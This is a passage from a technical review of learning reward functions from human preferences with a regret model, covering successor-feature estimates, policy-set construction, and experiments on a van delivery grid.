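The program can avoid the negative values by setting the state value to the highest Q̂(s, a) over the available actions. This is at least as high as V̂(s), no higher than V*(s), and requires no extra successor features. In the example, it gives B its correct value of 1, which corrects both steps there and restores the preference of 0.88. However, no formula can make up for a missing policy in every case. The value of A stays at 3, so going direct still gets a regret of 4 when it should be 6.

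All of this assumes exact successor features. When a program learns them from experience, some will be too high, and taking the maximum tends to select those, so V̂ can exceed V*. Barreto and colleagues mention the same risk for GPI, where an overestimated value may determine which action the agent takes. In their experiments, the agent kept updating the successor features of whichever policy supplied the maximum.

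### Storing a policy for every reward

The bound B suggests spreading the stored weights out evenly. Barreto and colleagues propose adding a policy only if its weights are further than some threshold from all those already stored, or, once memory is full, replacing the stored policy whose weights are nearest to the new ones. The number of policies needed for even spacing grows quickly as features are added. With five values per weight, there are 25 combinations for two features and 15,625 for six.

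It is also wasteful, because many weight vectors have the same optimal policy. For the van, one policy is optimal at every coin price above 3. We want a set that contains an optimal policy for each weight vector, with no duplicates. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with trade-offs between goals such as speed and battery use, call this a convex coverage set. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) shows that choosing policies for successor features is the same problem as finding a convex coverage set. Each reward feature corresponds to one objective, and its weight is how much that objective matters.

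Their algorithm is a version of an older method called optimistic linear support. It assumes that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and it works like this:

1. Plan for each extreme weight vector, which puts all the weight on one feature, and store the resulting policies with their successor features.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes from one to another.
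3. For each corner weight, compute an optimistic estimate of the optimal value, which is the highest value consistent with all the planning problems solved so far. Subtract the best stored value to get the largest improvement that is still possible.
4. Plan for the corner weight with the largest possible improvement. If this yields a policy with new successor features, store it and update the corners.
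5. Stop when no corner weights are left to check.

To try this on the van, we have to replace fuel used with its negative, so that more of either feature is better. Let p be the weight on coins and 1 − p the weight on saving fuel, which corresponds to a coin price of c = p/(1 − p).

| Round | p | Coin price c | Best policy | Best stored value before | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | −1 |
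| 2 | 1 | fuel is free | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 2 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After two rounds, policies 1 and 3 are equally good at p = 2/3, the only new corner. The straight line between the two known optimal values reaches 1 there, so the improvement could be as large as 4/3. Planning shows that it is 1/3 and finds policy 2, which creates new corners at p = 1/2 and p = 3/4. The improvement at each could be as large as 1/4, but planning finds none at either, so the algorithm stops. It has planned five times and found all three policies.

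Checking only the corners is enough because the gap between the optimal value and the best stored value is largest at a corner. Between corners, the optimal value is convex and the best stored value is linear, so the gap is convex. If the gap is zero at every corner, it is therefore zero everywhere. If the planner is imperfect and finds policies within ε of optimal, the finished set still contains a policy within ε of optimal for any weights. A user can also stop early, once no possible improvement is larger than ε.

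Alegre and colleagues (2022) tested the algorithm on three tasks. The first, Deep Sea Treasure, is a small grid in which a submarine chooses between nearby treasures and more valuable ones further away. The coverage set has ten policies, one for each treasure. After three rounds, the program had stored only three policies, but the GPI policy was already optimal for every weight vector. The stored set was not complete until round 13. Three rounds are therefore enough for an agent that acts well, but someone estimating regret from the stored values needs all 13.

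The second task was a larger grid with three kinds of object. The algorithm kept improving there, while a competing method that had performed better for the first five rounds stopped improving. The third task used a robot arm with four targets. The algorithm solved it after five rounds, and the competing methods had not matched that result after fifteen. Until the fifth round, the GPI policy was again clearly better than the best stored policy.

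The main obstacle is that, in general, the number of corner weights grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, report that the number of policies in a coverage set often does too. One-hot features, which can represent any reward on a finite set of transitions, are therefore a poor match for this method. Brantley and colleagues had a similar problem when they approximated their regions by keeping only the furthest point in each of a fixed set of directions. This left some error in directions they had not optimised for, which shrank as they stored more points but was larger in tasks with more features.

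### Coverage for regret

A coverage set built for transfer may not be good enough for estimating regret. Alegre and colleagues average each policy's successor features over the starting states, so if the van always starts in the same place, a policy can count as optimal even if it would drive badly in streets it never reaches. A segment shown to a person may well go through those streets, especially if it shows bad driving.

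The remedy is to give every state some chance of being the starting state while building the set. A policy with the best possible average value must then have the best possible value in each state, because a single policy can achieve all of those maxima at once. Its action values are then optimal too. The set may be larger, since two policies that differ only in a remote street now count as different, although the van example needs three policies either way.

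The signs of the weights are another difficulty. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 restricts little, because dividing them all by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but requiring them to be non-negative is a significant restriction. If we know in advance that fuel is bad and coins are good, we can flip the sign of the fuel feature, as above. A preference learner may not have this information, and its weights can take either sign during training. Including each feature twice, once with its sign flipped, covers all the cases, but it doubles the number of features, and the computation required grows exponentially with that number.

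### Other policy sets

The simplest alternative is to pick weights at random and plan for each, as Knox and colleagues did in their regret experiments. Random weights were a baseline in the 2022 tests of optimistic linear support. They kept improving the set of policies, but on the robot arm they needed more rounds than optimistic linear support to produce a good set. Random selection will inevitably waste some planning on weights for which the program already has an optimal policy. Alegre and colleagues describe a method by Nemecek and Parr that also trains on random weights, but uses an upper bound on the optimal value to decide whether to keep a new policy. That bound equals the optimistic estimate in step 3 above.

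Worst-case policy iteration, a competing method by Zahavy and colleagues, repeatedly finds the weights for which the best stored policy earns the least reward, then plans a new policy for them. This quickly produces varied policies, but the method stops once it can't improve the worst case, even if the stored policies are still poor for other weights. In Deep Sea Treasure, it learned nothing more after solving the task with the lowest optimal value. The worst-case value is the wrong target for estimating regret, because a policy with a low value has no regret if that value is optimal.

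Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, use only one policy per feature. Each policy collects its own feature and avoids the others. They prove that GPI on this set achieves the highest possible total reward for any weights if transitions are deterministic, the agent can collect each feature without touching the others, and there is no discounting. In their experiments with two kinds of item on a grid, two such policies did well on all 17 test tasks, and adding up to three more made no difference. A set built this way did poorly in Alegre and colleagues' larger grid, probably because returns there were discounted.

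Even where the proof applies, this set is a bad choice for estimating regret. Suppose a grid holds five red and five green items, each worth 1. One stored policy collects the red items and the other collects the green items, so each earns 5. The GPI policy collects all ten and is optimal, but V̂ is 5, half the optimal value.

The gap between V^GPI and V̂ can also guide the search for new policies. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that again checks corner weights, but starts with the one where the GPI policy beats the best stored policy by the most. This improvement is guaranteed, whereas the optimistic estimate is only an upper bound. In round 3 of the van example, the GPI gap is 1/3, exactly the improvement that planning found, while the optimistic estimate was 4/3. The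 paper proves that the algorithm finishes in a finite number of steps with a complete set, or a nearly complete one if its planner is imperfect. The criterion suits regret estimation because the gap is a part of V̂'s error that we can measure without knowing V*.

Alegre and colleagues (2025) instead try to use fewer policies. Their algorithm builds on the option keyboard, in which a second, learned policy chooses the weights that GPI uses in each state. For example, the agent might act as if only speed mattered on one stretch of road and as if only the lane mattered on the next. They prove that, with ideal training, the algorithm finds a set of base policies that is no larger than the coverage set and lets the keyboard produce an optimal policy for any weights. On Minecart, a standard test with three features, two or three base policies were enough for near-optimal returns. On a robot-arm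 task with two, four, six and eight features, the algorithm's lead over optimistic linear support grew with the number of features, even though half of its training went to the second policy.

The saving doesn't easily carry over to regret, because the base policies' successor features give only the base policies' values. Computing V* with a dot product would also require successor features for the combined policies, and a set of those large enough to cover all weights is again a coverage set. Another option, used in the paper's experiments, is a single neural network that takes the weights as an extra input and outputs the successor features of a policy trained for them. It needs no list of policies and can interpolate between the weights it was trained on. But it can overestimate as well as underestimate values, so its estimates are no longer guaranteed to stay below V*.

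## How is a reward function learned from preferences with these estimates?

A stored policy set gives quick estimates of V* and Q* for any reward weights. Knox and colleagues use these estimates in a fitting procedure that they call Algorithm 1:

1. Take a set of policies as input.
2. For each policy π, estimate the successor features ψ^π(s, a) of every state-action pair and ψ^π(s) of every state, and store both.
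3. Use the estimated regrets under the current weights w to predict each preference in the dataset, and adjust w to lower the cross-entropy loss. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.
4. Return w.

All the planning needed to learn w happens before step 3, when the program first uses a preference. After that, learning takes only dot products and gradient steps. The final w doesn't have to match the weights of any stored policy. In the experiments, the program ran value iteration once more on the learned reward and followed the resulting policy, not a stored one. Errors in the estimated regrets therefore affect behaviour only through w.

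### Replacing the maximum

The estimate V̂(s) is the highest value of any stored policy. Knox and colleagues replace this maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the highest values:

Ṽ(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ(s) [ψ^πᵢ(s)·w]

pᵢ(s) = exp(ψ^πᵢ(s)·w / T) / Σⱼ exp(ψ^πⱼ(s)·w / T)

The weights pᵢ are a softmax of the stored policies' values, and the constant T is its temperature. Q̃(s, a) has the same form, with ψ^πᵢ(s, a) in place of ψ^πᵢ(s).

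In the van example with w = (−1, 2), the three policies have values of −1, 0 and −1 from A. At T = 1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so Ṽ(A) is −0.42 when it should be 0. At T = 0.001, the setting that Knox and colleagues used, the second policy gets nearly all the weight. A weighted average can't exceed the highest value and, by a standard result, this one falls below it by at most T times the natural logarithm of the number of policies. With 70 policies and T = 0.001, that limit is about 0.004, which is negligible next to the error from missing policies.

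The formula printed in the paper is different. It takes each policy's value, raised to the power 1/T, and divides it by the sum of the values, also raised to that power. At a coin price of 5, the values from A are −1, 3 and 5, which sum to 7, so policy 3 would get a weight of (5/7)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The other two weights would be even smaller, making the estimate about 0 instead of 5. Raising each term of the sum to the power separately would fix this case, but the formula would still fail when the values are all negative. At a coin price of 0, the values are −1, −2 and −5, and an even power such as 1,000 would select −5, the worst of them. *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, an honours thesis by Hatgis-Kessell, one of the paper's authors, describes the step as a softmax with a low temperature. A softmax normally uses exponentials, so the printed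 powers are probably a mistake in notation.

Knox and colleagues say they use the softmax because it allows gradient-based optimisation with current tools and makes the loss function linear. The first reason is debatable, since common software can differentiate a maximum by using the gradient of the largest term. The second can't be literally true, because the softmax weights depend on w and the loss contains a logarithm. The softmax does provide a smooth transition when two policies are nearly tied, but at T = 0.001 the transition is very narrow. A policy whose value is only 0.01 higher gets over 20,000 times the weight of its rival.

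To predict a preference, the program uses the regret model's formula with Ṽ and Q̃ in place of V* and Q*.

### The gradient

As long as the same stored policies have the highest values, each estimate is just ψ·w for a fixed ψ. The weights then factor out of the difference between the two estimated regrets, and the prediction becomes logistic(x·w), where

x = Σ over σ₂ of [ψ(s) − ψ(s, a)] − Σ over σ₁ of [ψ(s) − ψ(s, a)]

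Each ψ comes from the policy with the highest value for that state or state-action pair. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options, and its inputs are differences between successor features. If P is the predicted probability that the person prefers σ₁, and μ₁ is the first entry of the label, one step of gradient descent with step size η is

w ← w + η(μ₁ − P)x

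The weights barely change if the prediction was already right, but a surprising choice changes them a lot, mostly in the features on which the two segments differ.

Suppose w = (−1, 2), the program has stored all three van policies, and a person prefers taking the detour at A to going direct. Both segments start at A, so the state value cancels and x is the difference between the two actions' successor features:

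x = ψ(A, detour) − ψ(A, direct) = (2, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1)

The dot product x·w is −1 + 2 = 1, so the predicted probability of this choice is logistic(1), or 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the update adds 0.5 × 0.27 × (1, 1) to the weights, which gives w = (−0.87, 2.13) and raises the probability to 0.78. The person chose to use one more unit of fuel to get one more coin. This suggests that coins are worth more, or fuel matters less, than the initial weights implied. The update moves both weights equally because either explanation fits the choice.

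The table shows what happens if the program keeps learning from this one preference.

| Update | w before | Coin price in units of fuel | x | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 2) | 2.00 | (1, 1) | 0.73 |
| 2 | (−0.87, 2.13) | 2.47 | (1, 1) | 0.78 |
| 3 | (−0.76, 2.24) | 2.97 | (1, 1) | 0.82 |
| 4 | (−0.66, 2.34) | 3.52 | (4, 2) | 0.88 |
| 5 | (−0.43, 2.45) | 5.72 | (4, 2) | 0.96 |

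After the third update, a coin is worth more than three units of fuel, so the scenic road is now the best way to continue from B. The successor features of the detour change from (2, 1) to (5, 2), and x changes with them. The fourth update moves the fuel weight by 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the third, even though the preference is the same and the prediction had already improved.

With no other data, the fuel weight would soon turn positive, and the learned reward would favour burning fuel. Other preferences prevent this. Suppose the person also prefers finishing at B to taking the scenic road. At w = (−1, 2), this preference has x = (1, 0) − (4, 1) = (−3, −1) and a predicted probability of 0.73. If we add the first update for each preference, the coin weight stays at 2 and the fuel weight goes from −1 to −1.27. The fuel weight falls because the second comparison has a fuel difference of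 three units and the first has a difference of only one.

### Flat regions and kinks

Fitting the partial return model to a linear reward is also logistic regression, with x as the difference between the segments' feature totals. This x does not depend on w, so the loss is convex and gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The regret model does not have this guarantee because its x depends on which policies are best, which depends on w.

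Suppose someone prefers the detour at A to finishing at B. Between coin prices of 1 and 3, both actions are optimal, so both regrets are zero and the predicted probability is 0.5. The successor features also cancel, so x = (0, 0) and the preference has no effect on the weights. Above a price of 3, finishing becomes a mistake, x becomes (3, 1), and the loss starts to fall. But if the program starts at a price of 2, this preference can't move it out of the flat region, so some other preference has to. If the program has not stored policy 3, the flat region extends to every price above 1.

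A higher temperature would let policies that aren't currently the best influence the gradient, but it would also make the values less accurate. At T = 1, for example, the estimated regret of the detour at A is −0.27 when it should be 0.

### Settings in the experiments

To build the policy set for the delivery task, Knox and colleagues drew each of the six reward weights at random from nine values: −50, −10, −2, −1, 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50. For each weight vector, they used value iteration to find the optimal policy that chooses evenly among tied actions, and its successor features. They kept the policy if its successor features differed from all those already stored, and stopped after 300 redundant policies in a row. For the task on which they collected human preferences, this gave 70 reward functions.

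The stopping rule is fairly strict. If policies that the program hadn't found yet accounted for 1% of the draws, 300 redundant draws in a row would have a probability of only about 5%. But the rule only tests coverage of the nine values, while gradient descent can reach any weights in between. The nine values suit this task well because they include all of its reward values. According to Hatgis-Kessell, a move gives −1, bricks and roadblocks subtract 1 more, a coin adds 1, and the episode ends with +50 at the destination or −50 at a sheep. Someone who doesn't know the rough size of the rewards might choose a worse range.

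Knox and colleagues made the problem harder in one respect. They computed the optimal policy for the true reward and removed every stored policy with the same successor features, because a real learner would be unlikely to have that policy in advance. The regret estimates can therefore be wrong even at the true reward weights.

Value iteration and successor features used a discount factor of 0.999 to keep feature totals finite, although the task is undiscounted. The discounting has little effect on good policies, since a destination 18 steps away keeps about 98% of its value.

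They fitted both models with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The learning rate was 0.5 for the regret model, with 5,000 passes over the data, and 2 for the partial return model, with 30,000 passes. They tuned these settings and the softmax temperature on synthetic preferences from the delivery task, first without noise, until each model reached 100% accuracy, and then with noise. This tuning required the true reward, which would not be available in practice.

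They also added a copy of every pair to each dataset, with the order and the label reversed. They write that this provides more training data and prevents the learner from picking up effects of the order. But both preference models depend only on the difference between two scores, so a reversed pair has exactly the same loss as the original. The copies therefore double the total loss without changing the best weights.

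### A loss that falls and spikes

During training, the regret model's loss repeatedly fell to a low level and then spiked. Knox and colleagues did not find the cause, but they worked around it by keeping the weights from the pass with the lowest loss instead of the final weights. Choosing weights by training loss can favour overfitting, but they found no sign of that with six linear features. For more complex rewards, they recommend checking the loss on preferences held out from training.

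One possible cause is a sudden change in which stored policy is best. Suppose the van is next to the destination, which is worth 50, and a person prefers driving in to driving away. If the estimated reward per move is −0.1, driving away has a regret of about 0.3, and the preference adds 0.55 to the loss. If the estimate rises to +0.1 and some stored policy drives around forever, that policy is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 at a discount factor of 0.999. Driving in then has a regret of 50, and the same preference adds 50 to the loss. This requires a change of only 0.2 in one weight, which Adam can make in a single step at a learning rate of 0.5. The large loss would then push the weight back below zero, and the cycle could start again.

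This would fit the pattern Knox and colleagues observed, but they don't report testing this explanation or any other. Smaller steps or a limit on the gradient's size would be obvious things to try. The spikes make it harder to decide when to stop training, since the last set of weights may be much worse than an earlier one.

### Where the policies could come from

Knox and colleagues call the choice of policies an important open question. Their intuition is that the set should be diverse and include some policies that do reasonably well under the rewards that come up during learning. They suggest four sources, which can be combined:

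- optimal policies for random reward weights, which they used themselves
- optimal policies for weights laid out in a regular pattern, such as a grid
- policies that imitate demonstrations from a separate dataset
- the optimal policy for the current estimate of the reward, added during learning

With six features, a full grid of the nine values above would require solving 9⁶ = 531,441 planning problems. Demonstrations avoid planning and are likely to show behaviour that people want. But an imitated policy may do badly in states that the demonstrator never visited, and segments can pass through those states.

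The program can focus its planning on the rewards it is estimating. It fits w with the policies it has, plans once to find the optimal policy for the fitted w, adds that policy and its successor features, and continues fitting. Suppose the van's program has stored only policies 1 and 2, and its estimated coin price rises to 3.5. Planning for that price finds policy 3, and adding it corrects the estimated regrets at both A and B.

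With this approach, planning can stop once the fit has settled and the set contains a policy that is optimal in every state for the current weights. The maximum over the set then gives the exact V* and Q* for those weights, so more planning would not change the estimates. The weights could still be a poor local minimum, and adding a policy changes the loss, which may move w. Knox and colleagues describe this approach but used only random weights in their experiments.

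### What the method costs

Exact regret would take 5,000 planning runs for each learned reward, while Algorithm 1 needs at least 370, enough to collect 70 policies and then find 300 redundant ones. It can reuse the policies for every dataset from the same environment. Knox and colleagues split their human preferences into as many as 100 training sets, so fitting a reward to each with exact regret would take up to 500,000 planning runs.

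Fewer planning runs don't always mean less computation. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions has 100 state values and 400 action values. With 70 policies and six features, computing all the estimates takes 500 × 70 × 6 = 210,000 multiplications per weight update. One sweep of value iteration updates only 400 action values. If the best policy for the current weights reaches the destination within about 20 steps, about 20 sweeps are enough, or 8,000 action-value updates. The gradient also requires the optimal policy's successor features, which take perhaps 12,000 more. By this rough count, exact planning for such weights takes less computation than the dot products.

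Exact planning takes a lot of computation when driving around forever is the best policy under the current weights. With a discount factor of 0.999, each sweep then removes only about 0.1% of the remaining error. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 6,900 sweeps, or 2.8 million updates, although starting from the previous solution would help. A modern computer can manage that, so exact planning was feasible on the delivery grid and would have avoided the errors of a limited policy set. The grid is useful mainly for testing an approximation meant for larger tasks.

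In those larger tasks, planning may mean a full training run in a simulator. If one run takes six hours, computing exact regret for 5,000 updates would take 30,000 hours, or more than three years, and each run would have to wait for the previous update. The 370 runs for a random policy set would take about three months on one machine, but they are independent, so 370 machines could finish them in six hours. Most of those runs would only confirm that there was little left to find. Adding ten policies during learning would take two and a half days, with the runs done one after another. In each case, the program also has to learn the successor features.

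Knox and colleagues list the processors they used but give no running times, so the actual time saved is unknown. They report that learning with Algorithm 1 is slower than learning with partial return, because the program must compute successor features and apply the softmax. For partial return, the program can add up each segment's features once, and each prediction then takes six multiplications. With 1,812 human preferences, each pass takes about 11,000 multiplications, compared with 210,000 for the regret estimates. The partial return model ran for six times as many passes, which offsets part of the difference.

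The extra computation may be worthwhile if it reduces the number of preferences people must provide, as it did in the experiments. The human study cost $2,145, or about $1.20 for each preference that Knox and colleagues kept after filtering. On a small grid, a dollar buys far more computation than Algorithm 1 needs for one preference. The comparison is less clear when each stored policy takes hours to train.

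## What have the experiments shown?

Experiments are needed to test both whether people's choices follow regret and whether regret estimated with successor features is accurate enough to learn a reward from. Either could be true without the other, since people might choose by regret when the estimate is too crude to use, or the estimate might work well even if nobody chooses that way.

### The delivery task

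Most of the evidence comes from Knox and colleagues' delivery task, in which every move of a van has a fuel cost, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, but each coin can at best cancel the fuel cost of one move, so circling gains nothing and the best plan from every cell is to drive to the destination. Knox and colleagues wanted people to spot bad driving easily but struggle to find the best route. This makes the task a fairly hard test for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

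Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants learned the rules on practice maps, with all rewards given in dollars, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. They could pick a segment, answer "same" or answer "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension quiz and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

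The preferences came in two rounds. The first gave 1,437, and Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models favour different segments. They ran the second round only because the partial return model had learned so badly from the first. It gave the other 375. (The paper prints 311, which doesn't add up to the total.)

### Do people judge by regret?

The participants had learned the true reward function, so Knox and colleagues could compute the exact partial return and regret of every segment and check which predicted the choices better. This test did not use successor features. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the data and measured its cross-entropy loss on the rest, repeating this so that each tenth was held out once. The partial return and regret models each had one fitted parameter, a scaling factor for the rewards that sets how noisy the choices are.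 They also fitted a model that combines the two, with separate weights for the start state's value, the partial return and the end state's value.

| Model | Mean loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column gives the geometric mean corresponding to each loss. None of the models predicts individual choices well, partly because an answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 to the loss under any of them. Partial return improves on guessing by about half as much as the mix does, and regret by about four fifths as much. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers made no difference to any model.

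The mix's average weights were −0.18 for V*(start), 0.34 for partial return and 0.32 for V*(end). Scaled so that the largest is 1, they are −0.53, 1 and 0.94. The regret model requires −1, 1 and 1, and the partial return model requires 0, 1 and 0. So people gave the end state's value nearly the full weight that the regret model requires, but the start state's value only about half.

Suppose one van drives three moves towards the destination, from a state worth 40 to a state worth 43, and another drives three moves away from it, from a state worth 46 to the same end state. Both have a partial return of −3, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 6. The two segments differ only in where they started, so under the fitted mix the first has a probability of logistic(0.18 × 6), or 0.75, of being preferred. If the start state had the same weight as partial return, the probability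 would be 0.88.

People clearly care about where a segment leaves the van. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the change in state value still correlated with people's choices, at about 0.3 or more. There is weaker evidence that people fully compare the segment with the best the van could have done from the same starting point.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Booth and Stone, studies whether people can learn to choose by a particular preference model. Three of its control groups, 29 people in all, answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" Always picking the segment with less regret matched 69% to 73% of their choices, depending on the group, while always picking the one with the higher partial return matched 54% to 60%. But the two segments in each pair began in the same state, so the start state's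 value cancelled out and these results don't measure how much people care about it.

### People with mistaken beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model requires people to know the optimal values as well as care about them. Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. One segment moves to the left edge, and another makes progress towards the treasure. Somebody who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer the first. A program that models the grid correctly, and assumes that the person does too, will infer that something at the left edge is rewarding.

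The alternative is the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus V(end), where V is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. This model predicts the same preferences as regret if transitions are deterministic, both segments start in the same state, and the person's estimates are correct. The regret learner calculates V* from the learned reward and the true transitions. The bootstrapped return learner fits V to the choices as a separate unknown, so it can fit the preference for the left edge with a high V there, without changing the learned reward.

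Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if people compare segments by imagining how each would continue and judging the whole. If a reward and V together reproduce all of these preferences, the reward ranks long-run behaviour correctly. They also simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One believed the grid had walls, and the other believed it wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range.

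That is a lot of comparisons for 25 cells. The program had to learn a reward and a value for every cell, while Knox and colleagues' learner had to learn only six reward weights, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But V itself accounts for some of the comparisons. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one simulated person's value estimates by up to eight, learning slowed considerably. It sped up when both segments ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

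Marklund and Van Roy list which learners recover a suitable reward from which kinds of choices. All three learners, including their own, which uses bootstrapped return, can fail if people choose by regret but calculate it from false beliefs about the transitions. Their model helps if people choose by adding up rewards and a guess about the future, but they tested this psychological assumption only on simulated people.

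Knox and colleagues' data can't settle the matter. Their participants had practised the game and passed a quiz on its rules, so they may have misjudged routes but probably had few false beliefs about how the van moves. The paper does test a variant of bootstrapped return that uses V* in place of the person's own estimate. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from the human choices, regret did at least as well as this variant for every amount of data tested.

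Assuming partial return works poorly as a fallback if people do take the future into account. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a learner that assumes partial return when people actually choose by bootstrapped return. With unlimited comparisons between single moves from the same state, the reward it learns for each state is that state's value plus a constant, so it treats a state that is only a means to later reward as rewarding in itself.

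Their example has three states. The agent usually waits a long time in an ordinary state before reaching a stepping stone, which costs 1 per step. From there it can move to a goal with reward M, which sends it back to the ordinary state. The stepping stone has a high value because the goal comes next. A learner that treats this value as reward makes the agent stay on the stepping stone forever, paying 1 per step, which is the worst average reward any policy can get. If the waits are long, this happens even when M is only slightly above 1. So it is better to handle mistaken beliefs by modeling them than by ignoring the future.

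### Learning from simulated choices

Knox and colleagues tested the learning procedure without the complications of human judgement, using computer-generated choices on 100 random grids. The grids were 5 to 10 cells high and 3 to 15 cells wide, with varying obstacles and reward values. Each learner received choices that followed its own model. The regret learner's choices were generated from exact regret, but it learned using estimated regret, so errors in the estimate could worsen its results, whereas the partial return learner needed no estimate.

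The table gives the number of grids on which each learner's reward led to a near-optimal policy. Near-optimal means a normalised mean return above 0.9, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1.

| Preferences | Regret | Partial return | Both succeeded | Neither succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 31 | 39 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 | 40 | 22 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | 66 | 10 |
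| 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 2 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 87 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 88 | 1 |

Knox and colleagues ran the experiment with and without noise in the choices, but don't say which version these counts describe. In both versions, the regret learner's returns were significantly higher at every dataset size except three preferences. The regret estimate was therefore good enough for its learner to outperform one with no estimation error. But the two learners were trained on different labels, so the result also reflects how informative regret-based choices are.

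On 30 of these grids, Knox and colleagues also varied the segment length from 1 to 20 moves. Longer segments helped the partial return learner a lot when choices had no noise, and at 20 moves it did about as well as the regret learner or slightly better. Length made little difference to the regret learner. That fits the earlier derivation, in which errors in estimated regret at intermediate states cancel out in deterministic tasks.

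A smaller experiment added random outcomes on 5-by-5 grids. The van could end the episode at a safe cell worth 50 or at a risky cell that gave a prize half the time and a loss otherwise. Each learner had 3,000 preferences, and the table shows how many of 10 grids it solved near-optimally.

| Prize / loss | Average of the gamble | Regret | Partial return, no noise | Partial return, noisy choices |
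|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The regret learner solved every grid, with and without noise. The second and fourth rows have the same problem as the earlier gamble with a prize of 11 or 9. Without noise, choices based on partial return are the same whether or not gambling is right. That explains why the partial return learner would fail in one of these rows, but it failed in both, and Knox and colleagues don't explain the second failure. They also don't explain why, with noisy choices, the partial return learner solved all ten grids in the fourth row but still none in the second. Noisy choices can show how far apart two outcomes are, but in both rows the outcomes differ by at least 50, so even a noisy chooser picks the better one almost every time.

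All the randomness in these tasks came at the end of an episode, so the extra error that random transitions can add to the estimate never arose. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the estimate would be in tasks such as driving in traffic, where the van has to keep driving after chance events.

Knox and colleagues also trained each learner on choices generated by the other model, and both did worse than on choices from their own model. The partial return learner did better on regret-based choices than the regret learner did on choices based on partial return, so regret is the riskier assumption if it is wrong. Marklund and Van Roy give an example of this risk. In a good state, staying has a tiny cost and leaving is free, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step costs 1. Someone who judges single moves by partial return prefers leaving. The regret learner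 infers from this preference that leaving is the better decision, so its agent leaves for the bad state.

### Learning from people's choices

Knox and colleagues randomly divided the 1,812 human preferences into equal training sets and learned a reward from each. With 181 or more preferences per set, both learners always reached near-optimal performance, and the regret learner had the higher return in all but three sets. With about 18, 36 or 91 preferences per set, the regret learner reached near-optimal performance more often. Its advantage in returns was statistically significant at 36 and 91 preferences but not at 18.

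The fitted mix had predicted the choices better than regret, with a loss of 0.55 against 0.57, but in this comparison regret matched or beat it at every training-set size, so the model that best predicts people's choices doesn't necessarily produce the best reward.

A harder test used the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same true reward function. The regret learner did better at three of the seven training-set sizes and about equally well at the other four, but none of the differences was significant, so the evidence for regret is weaker here than on the original map. The test is harder because a somewhat wrong reward can still lead to the right route on the original map, while the new maps give its errors more chances to produce a wrong route.

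The two learners differed most when trained on the first round of 1,437 preferences. The regret learner reached a normalised return of 0.999, while the partial return learner scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random. The cause is the constant-shift problem. In every first-round pair, both segments had the same number of moves before the end of the episode, so the partial return learner could not determine whether the reward for a move was negative or positive. If it learns a positive reward per move, its van drives around forever. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a true reward of −1 per move, that gives a return of about −1,000, which would explain the low score.

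The second round included pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other, and these fixed the problem. When Knox and colleagues removed only those pairs from the full dataset, the scores went back to −12.7 and 0.999. So the gap comes more from partial return's blind spot than from human psychology, and researchers who know about the blind spot can collect data that avoids it. The 0.999 is also good evidence for the estimate, because the program reached it after learning from real people's noisy choices, and even though Knox and colleagues had removed the truly optimal policy from its policy set.

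### Can people learn to choose by regret?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people's preferences to fit a chosen model. They steered some participants towards regret and others towards partial return, and compared each group with a control group. Whenever they learned a reward with the regret model, they used Knox and colleagues' successor-feature estimate, and on the delivery task they also reused that study's stored policies. Their experiments therefore don't independently test how to build a policy set.

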